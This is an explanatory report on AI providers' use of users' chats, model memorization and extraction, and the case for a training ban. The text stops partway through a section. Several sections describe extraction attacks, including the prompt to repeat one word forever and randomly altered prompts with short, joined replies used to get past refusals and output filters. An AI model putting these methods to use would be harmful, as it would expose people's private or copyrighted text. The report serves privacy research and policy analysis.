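# Would banning AI training on user data prevent the privacy problems seen at AI providers?

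## What AI providers do with users' conversations

An AI chatbot answers messages using a large language model, a program that predicts text and whose behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers called weights. The company that offers a popular chatbot, its provider, almost always controls the computers the model runs on, so it receives whatever users type or upload. User data means the prompts, uploads, replies and any user ratings, along with the account details attached to them.

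Many providers train models on some of their users' conversations, adjusting the models' weights so that their output changes. Some regulators and legislators object, and a few have forbidden the practice for certain data or certain people. Such a rule is a training ban if it applies even when the user has agreed to training. How much a ban would protect privacy depends on what else providers do with conversations, because training is only one of several uses and happens late.

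### The path of one message

When someone with a free ChatGPT account asks about a new prescription, OpenAI receives the question already linked to that person. Under its *US privacy policy* (version of 18 May 2026), the company collects the prompt along with the name, contact details and date of birth on the account. It also records the time of the request and the IP address, browser, device and general area it came from.

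Software then checks the text for misuse. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its services to prevent fraud, illegal activity and abuse. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published more about its checks. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) explains that specially trained versions of Claude act as classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and check conversations as they happen. Another process summarizes a user's exchanges across the whole account, which helps the company spot patterns such as an automated influence campaign. Staff may then read what the software flags.

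Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already de-identified (stripped of identifying details) and detached from the account. This last exception covers chats taken for model improvement, so a user who deletes the prescription question a month later may be too late to remove that copy. Files can also outlast the chat in which the user uploaded them if the service has saved them separately.

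A person may also read the conversation. OpenAI lists four grounds on which authorized staff and outside contractors may see user content: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing a fault, handling legal matters, and improving the models. The company logs this access and limits it to people who need it for their work. Switching training off removes only the last ground, though it is not a minor one. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts, reported that people were reading ChatGPT prompts to improve OpenAI's models and that some chats contained sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) put the number of paid readers in the hundreds.

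Finally, if the training setting is on, the conversation may enter a training set. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in these datasets before using them for training, but its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* does not describe those steps. If the person with the prescription had switched training off beforehand, the conversation would not have entered a training set or been read by people for that purpose. It would still have been logged, scanned and stored, and people could still have read it on the other three grounds.

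### Training, ratings and memory

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages, and user conversations do not play the same part in each.

Pre-training uses far more text than any other stage of training, much of it from the public web. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training software then computes a loss, which is lower when the model gave more probability to the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Predicting a stranger's phone number lowers the loss just as predicting the end of a proverb does, and models sometimes memorize particular passages, meaning they retain them and can later reproduce them.

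Fine-tuning then continues adjusting the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, often conversations with good replies. Real chats are an obvious source of these examples because they show what people ask for and where the model's replies fall short.

Ratings give a chatbot judgements to learn from instead of text to imitate. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a second model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, then adjust the chatbot's weights so that its replies score higher with that model. The ratings can come from hired raters or from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If a user clicks one of these buttons at OpenAI, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

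Chatbot memory works differently from training. The service saves notes about a user, such as a name or a dietary restriction, or looks up that user's earlier chats, and gives the model the relevant text along with the next prompt. This does not change the model's weights, and the notes affect only that user's sessions. Developers train models offline in periodic runs, as Christakis points out, so a model does not pick up one person's idea in the morning and repeat it to somebody else in the afternoon. But whatever a model absorbs in training becomes part of the model that everyone uses.

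Providers seldom specify which of these stages use consumer chats. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT improves by "further training on the conversations people have with it", which suggests the later stages but doesn't rule out pre-training. Christakis finds that "improvement", the word in most of the settings and policies, commonly covers at least four activities: training future models, post-training (the fine-tuning and rating-based stages together), building the safety classifiers, and ordinary product analysis and debugging. A single setting may control only some of these. Anthropic, for instance, may still use conversations flagged by its classifiers to improve its trust-and-safety models when the user has turned model improvement off. This is also training, though few users would think of it when they see the setting.

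### What the policies permit

Outsiders cannot watch a training run, so most of what they know about it comes from documents that companies must publish by law. In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and requires a legal ground for each use, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest, which is also a ground in UK law, lets a company use personal data without consent when the user's interests do not outweigh its own. The GDPR also imposes purpose limitation, which bars a company from collecting data for one stated purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. It gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation, which it calls special category data. The broader term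 is sensitive data.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The most comprehensive state law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), lets companies collect personal data but gives Californians rights over it, including the rights to know what a company holds, to have it deleted and to limit the use of sensitive information. It also requires companies to have a comprehensive privacy policy.

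*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers: Amazon (Nova), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI), Microsoft (Copilot) and OpenAI (ChatGPT). By some estimates, the six hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The team collected 28 documents by taking each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening new accounts to see the notices shown to new users. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from the CCPA, with some from the GDPR and some of their own for AI training. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

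King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default. Where users can refuse at all, the arrangement is opt-out, meaning the provider uses their data unless they object, rather than opt-in, which would require their agreement first. The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. OpenAI states the practice outright. Anthropic's policy required opt-in until September 2025, when it moved to training by default under a change announced that August, before the paper came out. Amazon's written policies do not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in the Nova interface that Amazon may review and retain users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table marks Amazon's default as not specified.

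Most of these policies describe what the company "may" do. King and colleagues read "may train" as "trains" unless the company says it doesn't. That is a sensible presumption for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but a policy only lists what a company allows itself to do, and readers can't tell from it what share of chats ends up in a training set.

According to the paper, Amazon, Google and OpenAI state that they may train on files users upload, while Microsoft excludes the contents of files. Microsoft and Meta may combine chats with data from their other products, including, for Microsoft, the search engine Bing and users' interactions with advertisements. Four of the six providers also appear to train on children's chats. Google does so only if a teenager opts in, and for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI the researchers infer it from the lack of any separate treatment of teenage accounts.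 The inference is weakest for Amazon, because the paper's summary table lists it as not allowing teenage accounts.

Microsoft was the only one of the six providers to describe removing specific kinds of personal data, such as names, phone numbers, addresses and account identifiers, from chats before training on them. King and colleagues doubt that such filtering is enough, because conversations include context that forms do not. A record may show that someone is HIV-positive, but a chat in which that person asks for advice may also show that they were infected through intravenous drug use. Removing their name would leave those details in the chat.

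Practical details were often hard to find. For OpenAI alone, the researchers had to code six documents: the main policy, a data-processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions. The other documents contained material facts about the use of chats that were missing from the main policy, which is supposed to be comprehensive by law.

Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes in France, studied a different set of services and used a wider range of evidence. His study, published in March 2026, covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI) and the Chinese service DeepSeek. Between 1 and 23 February 2026, he collected their privacy policies, terms, help pages, in-product warnings and switches, and the companies' public announcements. He excluded business plans, minors and voice conversations, as well as Copilot and Meta AI because they are embedded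 in larger platforms with their own data flows. He did not audit the companies' internal practices, and where their documents were ambiguous, he recorded the ambiguity as a finding.

Like King and colleagues, he finds that each of the five services permits some training on consumer chats unless the user acts. DeepSeek is the least certain case, because its policy mentions both training and a right to opt out but doesn't make clear where the control is or what it covers. Google's "Keep Activity" setting, which saves a user's Gemini chat history, also makes those chats available for improving Google's models, so a person who wants to return to old conversations has a reason to leave it on.

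All five providers also reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google prominently warns Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The others disclose human review in help pages and policies, and none of the five specifies when a particular chat will be selected. Google and Anthropic detach a chat from the account before review, but the chat can still identify people because users name themselves and others in what they write. Filtering has the same limitation. Christakis proposes a separate "Sealed Mode" for the most sensitive conversations. He also reports a newer commercial use of conversations, in ads that OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in February 2026 with personalization on by default. OpenAI's May 2026 policy provides for personalized ads on its Free and Go plans, subject to the user's settings.

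### Consumer accounts and business accounts

All of this concerns services for individuals. Providers sell the same models to companies, schools and hospitals under separate contracts, which usually include a promise not to train on the customer's data. OpenAI makes that promise by default for the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT and for its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, though organizations may opt in to sharing. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) states that the changes do not apply to Claude for Work, the government and education versions of Claude, or the company's API.

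Whether customers have privacy by default depends on the kind of contract they have, and organizations with enough bargaining power get it because they would not sign otherwise. King and colleagues describe a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy by default. This is slightly inaccurate, because OpenAI trains on ChatGPT Pro subscribers' chats unless they opt out.

The promise covers training, but providers still store conversations, and other people may be able to read them. By default, OpenAI keeps business chats until a user deletes them, though the owner of an Enterprise account can set a shorter period of at least 90 days. Administrators of a business account may be able to read its members' conversations, a risk that people with private accounts don't face. Anthropic automatically deletes API customers' data within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s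 data?*, with exceptions for enforcing its rules, for legal duties and for customers who have negotiated other terms, including no retention at all.

Providers can change even negotiated terms when they become worried about misuse. Anthropic's *Covered models* sets out a default for the company's most capable models, beginning with those released in June 2026, of keeping prompts and replies for at least 30 days on every platform, including business ones. Business customers objected, and the company gave way less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Business customers already have a no-training rule and their disputes have moved on to storage, so their experience is a rough preview of a training ban.

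### Defaults at the main providers

These terms change often, sometimes within a few months, so each row below gives the date of its source documents. The OpenAI documents run up to 2 December 2026, and Anthropic's retention terms date from July 2026. The Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek rows rely mainly on documents Christakis collected in February 2026, and the last three rows on policies King and colleagues read in May 2025.

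| Service and date | Training on consumer chats | Retention | Human review | Business tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, January to December 2026) | On unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days, with exceptions; temporary chats up to 30 days | For abuse, support and legal matters; for model improvement unless the user opts out | No training by default |
| Claude (Anthropic, July 2026; training and review from Christakis, February 2026) | On unless the user turns it off | Deleted chats gone within 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if training is on; flagged chats up to 2 years | For safety and misuse; for improvement depending on settings and feedback | Consumer training terms do not apply |
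| Gemini (Christakis, February 2026) | Generally on while "Keep Activity" is on | 18 months by default in May 2025; reviewed chats up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them | For safety, feedback and model improvement, with a prominent warning | Outside the study's scope |
| Grok (Christakis, February 2026) | On unless the user opts out | Private chats about 30 days; no separate period given for reviewed chats | For model performance, misuse and legal duties | Outside the study's scope |
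| DeepSeek (Christakis, February 2026) | Permitted; opt-out exists but its location is unclear | No clear period for reviewed chats | For security and operations | Outside the study's scope |
| Copilot (King and colleagues, May 2025) | On, with an opt-out | Not indefinite | Not specified | Usually excluded from training |
| Meta AI (King and colleagues, May 2025) | On, with no clear opt-out | Indefinite | Contractors have described reading chats | Usually excluded from training |
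| Amazon Nova (King and colleagues, May 2025) | Permitted by an interface notice | Indefinite | Permitted by the same notice | Usually excluded from training |

The "usually excluded" entries reflect a general finding about the six developers. King and colleagues did not report a separate result for each company's business contracts.

A more recent source supports the older rows, at least on whether the companies still collect chats for improvement. In late September 2026, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) listed Copilot, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI, along with ChatGPT and Claude, among the services that collect conversations to improve their responses. As Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) notes, Meta's rules differ from country to country, and users in the European Union have ways to object that the American policy of May 2025 did not clearly offer.

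According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the five-year retention period applies to de-identified copies in the training pipeline, and only for chats that a user starts or resumes after the training setting is on. The company also keeps anything a user submits as feedback for five years. If its safety software flags a chat, Anthropic keeps the scores the software assigned for up to seven years, long after the chat itself should have been deleted. Turning the training setting off withdraws both old and new chats from future training, but it doesn't affect training runs in progress or models already trained on those chats.

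## How a model can reveal the data it was trained on

Once a provider has trained a model on a chat, the privacy risk depends on how much of the chat the model has memorized and whether anyone can get it back out (extraction). Researchers have shown that both happen with text from books and websites, but they know much less about users' conversations.

### Why models memorize some text

Each training step makes the actual next token in the training text a little more probable. For most text, general adjustments help most, because a model that captures English grammar predicts millions of passages better at once. But no general pattern predicts a person's nine-digit identity number. A model with no information about the number gives each digit a probability of about one in ten. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each digit is a token, the whole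 number has a probability of about one in a billion. The loss on that passage can fall much further only if the weights change to make those digits likely after the words that precede them. If training raises the probability of each digit to 95%, the model will produce the full number about 63% of the time when a prompt supplies those words.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a training passage as memorized if the model gives it unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights hold information about it. Extracting the passage also requires a prompt that makes the model reproduce it, and for some memorized passages no prompt does so reliably.

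*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarizes results from the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who found that memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the amount of context in the prompt. Larger models have more room for details that general patterns don't cover, and each copy of a passage pushes the weights in the same direction. A longer prompt doesn't change the weights, but it reveals more of what the model has memorized. Many documents contain the words "my address is", so the predictions after that phrase are spread over many continuations. If the model has memorized one person's email, fifty tokens copied exactly from it will concentrate the predictions on what that person wrote next.

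Among similar languages, models also tend to memorize more of the text in those with less training data, according to research that *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews.

On this evidence, most conversations should carry a fairly low risk, because they usually appear in the training data only once and an outsider rarely knows how they begin. The risk is higher for text that people paste repeatedly, such as a CV or an email signature, and for conversations that someone else, such as a former partner or a colleague, partly knows.

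If a provider fine-tunes a model on chats, the risk also depends on whether developers compute the loss on the whole conversation or only on the chatbot's replies. Outsiders can't see which they chose. The second option, called masking the user's words, does not directly reward the model for predicting what the user typed, but the model is still trained on any reply that repeats the user's diagnosis or address. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants secret codes in fine-tuning data to study how masking affects memorization. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) uses fine-tuning without masking to test whether someone who knows a chatbot's reply can recover the private prompt behind it. The models are diffusion language models, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so an attacker can supply the end of a conversation and try to recover the beginning.

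### Measuring memorization with a planted secret

To find out whether a model has memorized a secret, researchers need to know the secret in advance. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini and colleagues did this by inserting made-up sequences, called canaries, into the training data. A canary might be a sentence containing a random number. After training, they compared the probability the model gave to the planted number with the probability it gave to other numbers in the same format, and worked out where the planted number ranked. They called the resulting score exposure:

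exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers if leading zeros count, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, the second term is zero and the exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. Each doubling of the rank lowers the exposure by one bit.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure | Chance that a number absent from training would rank at least as high |
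|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits | One in a billion |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | One in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 bits | One in a thousand |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 bit | One in two |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0 bits | Certain |

*Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, explains that an exposure of 0 means no memorization. But a secret that was never in the training data usually scores above 0, because its rank is random. Half of all unseen numbers score at least 1 bit, and the average is about 1.4. A score of 5 bits on a single canary is therefore weak evidence, since about one unseen number in 32 would score at least that high by chance. A score of 20 bits would almost never happen by chance. The maximum score depends on how many candidates the researchers rank. With 1,000 candidates it is about 10 bits, so raw scores from different studies aren't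 directly comparable.

Measuring exposure can reveal memorization before the model leaks anything. If the planted number ranks 1,000th out of a billion, the model will probably never produce it in a reply, but someone who could read the model's probabilities would need at most a thousand guesses to find it. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the measure as particularly useful for rare or unique information, which includes most of what people would want a chatbot to keep private. Carlini and colleagues also used it on Google's Smart Compose, a commercial product that suggests text as people write emails. Providers can run this test on their own models because they control the training data, while outsiders usually have only the model's replies.

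### Extracting text from deployed models

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that a model's replies could be enough to recover text it was trained on. They had a model generate a large amount of text, partly from prompts taken from the web, and ranked the samples by how likely they were to come from the training data. They recovered hundreds of passages word for word, some rare and sensitive.

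In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from several models. ChatGPT was harder to attack because OpenAI had trained it to answer as an assistant rather than continue whatever text it received. The researchers got around this by telling it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. Eventually the output drifted into other text, some of which matched real documents. OpenAI hadn't published its training data, so the researchers compared the output with a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

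Most later studies use a simpler test, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes. Researchers take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly.

A match can mislead, because a good model can also predict text it was never trained on. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. With Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, the method finds a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about the shots you don't take. It also finds one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after Meta trained the model.

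To estimate how much apparent extraction is ordinary prediction, Cooper and colleagues also test comparable text from after the model's training. For OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, they used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its cutoff date and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. Given the first 50 tokens, the model produced the next 10 correctly for 7.54% of the older passages. The newer passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. When the test required the next 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the older passages. The false-positive rate was 0.04%, based on a single match that turned out to be text already in the training data.

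Memorization varies widely around this average from one document to another. In a separate experiment, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books in its training data, comparing each with a newer book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

Much of this memorized text would be practically impossible to extract by repeated sampling. A memorized passage may have a probability of only 10⁻²¹, which can still be far higher than that of comparable text the model has never seen. Someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. If attempts are limited to 100,000, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* falls from 68.5%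 to 12.3%.

All these figures come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose probabilities researchers can read directly. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3) through their ordinary developer interfaces between mid-August and mid-September 2025.

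The researchers gave each model a sentence or two from the opening of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers altered the instruction at random, for example by swapping letters for similar symbols or shuffling the words, and tried up to 10,000 versions until one worked. If the model continued the opening closely enough, they kept asking for more without giving it any more of the book. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original almost exactly and came in the right order.

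The researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude after 258 altered prompts, 76.8% from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok. They recovered 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which took 5,179 altered prompts and stopped at the end of the first chapter. These figures come from the most successful settings, which differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards. Most experiments recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that they expected models to have memorized.

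All four models are old now, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot by the end of November 2025. Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies of the weakness on 9 September 2025, but three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Web text and private conversations

The text in these experiments came from published sources, which providers use whether or not they train on chats. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* (2024) notes that personal data in a model's output may come from scraping, the bulk copying of websites, or from what users typed. A ban on training on user data would affect only what users typed.

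In October 2026, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned of growing evidence that outsiders can extract a model's training data. The regulator noted that data scraped from the internet may include email signatures, passwords and the keys that software uses to log in to other services (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

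*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a scan of all the public datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, found 221,303 passwords, keys and similar credentials that still worked. The company estimates that one of the most damaging gave access to personal information on about 3.7% of the world's population. The scan doesn't show how many of these credentials a model would reproduce, but a ban on training with user data would leave all of them available to developers.

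Leaks of conversations are harder to detect, because researchers usually confirm extraction by finding the same text somewhere else. Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with public text, and Ahmed and colleagues had the books to compare against. A private chat has no public copy, so if a model printed part of one, these methods wouldn't flag it, and the person who wrote it would have to come across it by chance. A shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such leaks are rare.

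Planted secrets solve part of this problem, but they can also leak without a model revealing them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a cybersecurity newsletter, summarizes a test by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to popular AI services, each containing a unique web address and login credentials that would raise an alert if anyone used them. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos attributed this to security breaches at providers, unauthorized access to customers' prompts and poor handling of data, none of which requires a model to memorize anything.

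### Iruda

The South Korean chatbot Iruda (also written Lee Luda) raises the same question of how private text leaks. The Seoul startup Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it within three weeks.

Scatter Lab had built Iruda from private messages on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. People had submitted the messages to two of the company's other services, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed conversations. Science of Love gave dating advice, and according to The Korea Times (2021), its users didn't know the company was also using their messages to develop AI. The people they had exchanged messages with had even less reason to know.

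The Korea Times reported that Iruda had given out the names, addresses and bank account numbers of app users. Asia Business Daily's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* also described users' reports that Iruda had revealed real names and detailed addresses. Some users claimed that when they mentioned an ex-partner's pet name, Iruda replied in a tone like the ex-partner's. The company answered that it had removed names, phone numbers and addresses from the data. It suspended the service in January 2021 amid complaints about Iruda's offensive remarks about minorities.

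*The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the decision that South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission reached on 28 April 2021. Scatter Lab had trained Iruda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting their names, phone numbers or addresses, although it had claimed otherwise. The apps' login terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission ruled that users could not have understood from this that their messages would help to build a chatbot. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reported that the company had also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent. The commission found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won,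 about $92,900 at the time.

Iruda could repeat a private message without having memorized it. The program chose its replies from a response database, separate from its training data, that Scatter Lab had compiled from about 100 million KakaoTalk messages women in their twenties had sent to other people. The law firm Shin & Kim (2021), in *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점*, notes that the commission treated the use of this database, with personal details still in the messages, as a separate violation. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, revealing 22 names and 34 locations.

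A rule that banned only adjusting a model's weights with user data would have stopped Scatter Lab from training on the 9.4 billion messages. It would not have covered the response database or the files on GitHub, which exposed people's words more directly. The case is strong evidence that a company can misuse private conversations on a huge scale, but weak evidence of how often language models leak conversations they have memorized. The commission established what Scatter Lab did with the messages, but the reports that Iruda's replies included addresses and bank details came from users and the press.

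In June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each in compensation for using the messages, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised people's identities and that its training counted as scientific research. Scatter Lab has appealed.

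### What deduplication and filters leave behind

Providers that train on conversations can try to prevent leaks through deduplication, which removes repeated passages from the training data. Since memorization increases with repetition, this should help most with text that would otherwise appear hundreds of times. It does not protect text that appears only once, which includes most conversations.

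Deduplication is also hard to do completely, because copies often differ slightly. If someone pastes a CV into ten chats and changes the job title each time, a search for identical copies would treat them as ten separate documents. Cooper and colleagues count such near-duplicates as the same training text, since the model was still trained on the content.

Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the model, helps prevent the model from revealing text that appears only once in its training data.

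Other safeguards operate after training. Developers train models to refuse requests for copied text, and filters can check a reply before the user sees it. Ahmed and colleagues got past both. They limited the length of each reply, which helped to avoid output filters, and then joined the pieces together. Their altered prompts exploited the variation in a chatbot's replies, which lets an attacker keep trying. If one altered prompt in a thousand gets through, 5,000 attempts have a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

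Filters that look for exact copies also miss copies with small changes. Cooper and colleagues found that someone could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* from Llama 3.1 70B within 100,000 attempts if only exact copies counted, and at least 18.7% if up to five tokens in each 50-token passage could differ. Small differences may matter in a copyright dispute, but they seldom protect privacy, since an address with "Street" shortened to "St" still identifies the same home.

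Filtering for private conversations is also difficult because the filter needs a copy or fingerprint of a chat to recognize passages from it. The provider would therefore have to keep a record of the text it wanted to protect. Without this record, a filter can still search for general formats such as phone numbers, but it would miss context that identifies someone, as removing names before training does.

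### What a training ban would remove

If a provider never trains on conversations, its models can't memorize them. A ban is therefore more dependable against this risk than the other safeguards, and it would also protect against extraction methods that nobody has invented yet. This is especially valuable if a company publishes a model's weights or loses control of them, since an attacker could then study the probabilities directly and make as many attempts as their hardware allowed.

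A ban would not remove conversations from models already trained on them, unless it also required providers to retrain or withdraw those models. Providers could still train on personal information from the web, so a model could still reveal a phone number that appeared both in someone's chats and on an old web page. Systems that retrieve stored messages, as Iruda did, would also continue unless the ban specifically covered them.

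There is very strong evidence that models memorize training data and that outsiders can extract some of it, but much less evidence that this has harmed chatbot users. The high extraction rates come from famous books, which probably appear in training data many times, and the researchers knew how the books began. A chat usually isn't repeated like that, and an attacker usually doesn't know how it begins. The closest available figure comes from a test in which OLMo reproduced 0.74% of Wikipedia passages when researchers supplied the exact 50 tokens before each one. Even that rate is probably too high for an attacker who doesn't know what a person wrote, although a much lower rate could still affect many people among hundreds of millions of users. A ban would most help people whose details recur across many chats, and people with an ex-partner, colleague or relative who knows enough about a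 conversation to prompt for the rest.

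## The case for a training ban and the bans that exist

Supporters of a training ban argue that a model can't memorize text it never trained on, and that a provider that doesn't train on chats has less reason to keep and read them. They also argue that a ban protects people who cannot give consent, and that officials can enforce a flat ban more easily than a rule with conditions. Few governments have accepted all of these arguments. Most existing rules forbid training only on certain data or for a limited time, and some allow it if the user agrees.

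### Four arguments for a ban

The simplest argument for a training ban is that a model can't memorize conversations it never trained on. Other safeguards only lower the chance that a model repeats a conversation, and at the scale of a popular chatbot, even a low chance can mean many leaks. Nobody knows how often outsiders could extract conversations, but at a rate of one in a million, a provider that trained on a billion conversations would expose about a thousand.

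Training also reduces people's control over their information. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that European law lets people withdraw personal information from the web, but a model trained on that information may continue to reveal it. The paper discusses web pages, but the same is true of deleted chats. It also notes that differential privacy can make a model less accurate, so developers have to choose how much privacy to give up. Under a ban, the provider loses real examples of what people ask for, but nobody has to decide how much leakage to accept.

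One argument for a ban concerns storage. Under the companies' own policies, Anthropic keeps chats longer for training, and OpenAI lets people read them for training. A ban would remove that reason, and hackers, courts and curious employees can only get at conversations that a provider has kept.

In *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a summary of his bill on children's use of chatbots, US Senator Edward Markey also argues for changing the financial incentive to train chatbots in ways that encourage "extreme emotional attachment". A company that trains on conversations gains something from every extra hour a teenager spends talking. Subscriptions and advertisements also reward long conversations, so a training ban would weaken this incentive without removing it.

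Legislators don't seem to trust a training ban alone to reduce storage. The House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill that restricts training, also sets a separate five-year limit on keeping chats. Providers also store chats for security and legal reasons, as Anthropic's business customers found.

The strongest reason to prefer a ban to a consent rule is that consent protects only the person who gives it. When someone asks a chatbot how to help a brother with a gambling problem, the provider learns about the brother's addiction, and the user's account settings don't reflect the brother's wishes. The people on the other side of the KakaoTalk conversations used to build Iruda were in the same position. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as sorting a mailbox, make the problem much larger. One person's decision to connect an agent to an account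 with 500 correspondents affects all of them.

The law can ask a parent to decide for a child, but if the parent agrees to training, the child can't undo that choice after growing up, because the model has already learned from the chats. The People-First Chatbot Act would therefore bar providers from training on an under-18's chats even with a parent's consent, which they would need to process the chats at all.

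Both arguments are hard to apply consistently. Users often mention other people in ordinary chats, so a rule that fully protected third parties would stop training on nearly every conversation, including those of adults who had agreed to it. None of the lasting rules described below goes that far. A provider can leave out children's chats only if it knows which users are children. Asking for identity documents, or estimating age from what people write, means processing more personal data about everyone.

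The policing argument is that a ban leaves a regulator with fewer questions to answer. Officials have to weigh a company's interests against its users' when it relies on legitimate interest, and judge whether people really agreed when it relies on consent. The People-First Chatbot Act defines consent for adults with five conditions and five exclusions, any of which a company could dispute. For example, refusing must take no more steps than agreeing, and closing a notice doesn't count as agreement. Under a ban on training on children's chats, officials would only have to determine whether the provider trained on them and whether it knew, or should have known, the user's age. The ban is also easier for the company's engineers, who can leave out a whole group of accounts instead of tracking each person's changing choices.

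Even when a rule is clear, a regulator can't tell from a chatbot's replies whether a company has obeyed it. Exceptions and definitions can also make it unclear what the rule prohibits.

### Temporary orders in Italy and Brazil

On 30 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Newspapers described this as a ban on ChatGPT. The order did not single out training, but one of the Garante's objections was that OpenAI had no adequate legal ground for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people, that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about them, and that OpenAI did not check whether users were old enough. Ten days before the order, a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers'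 payment details.

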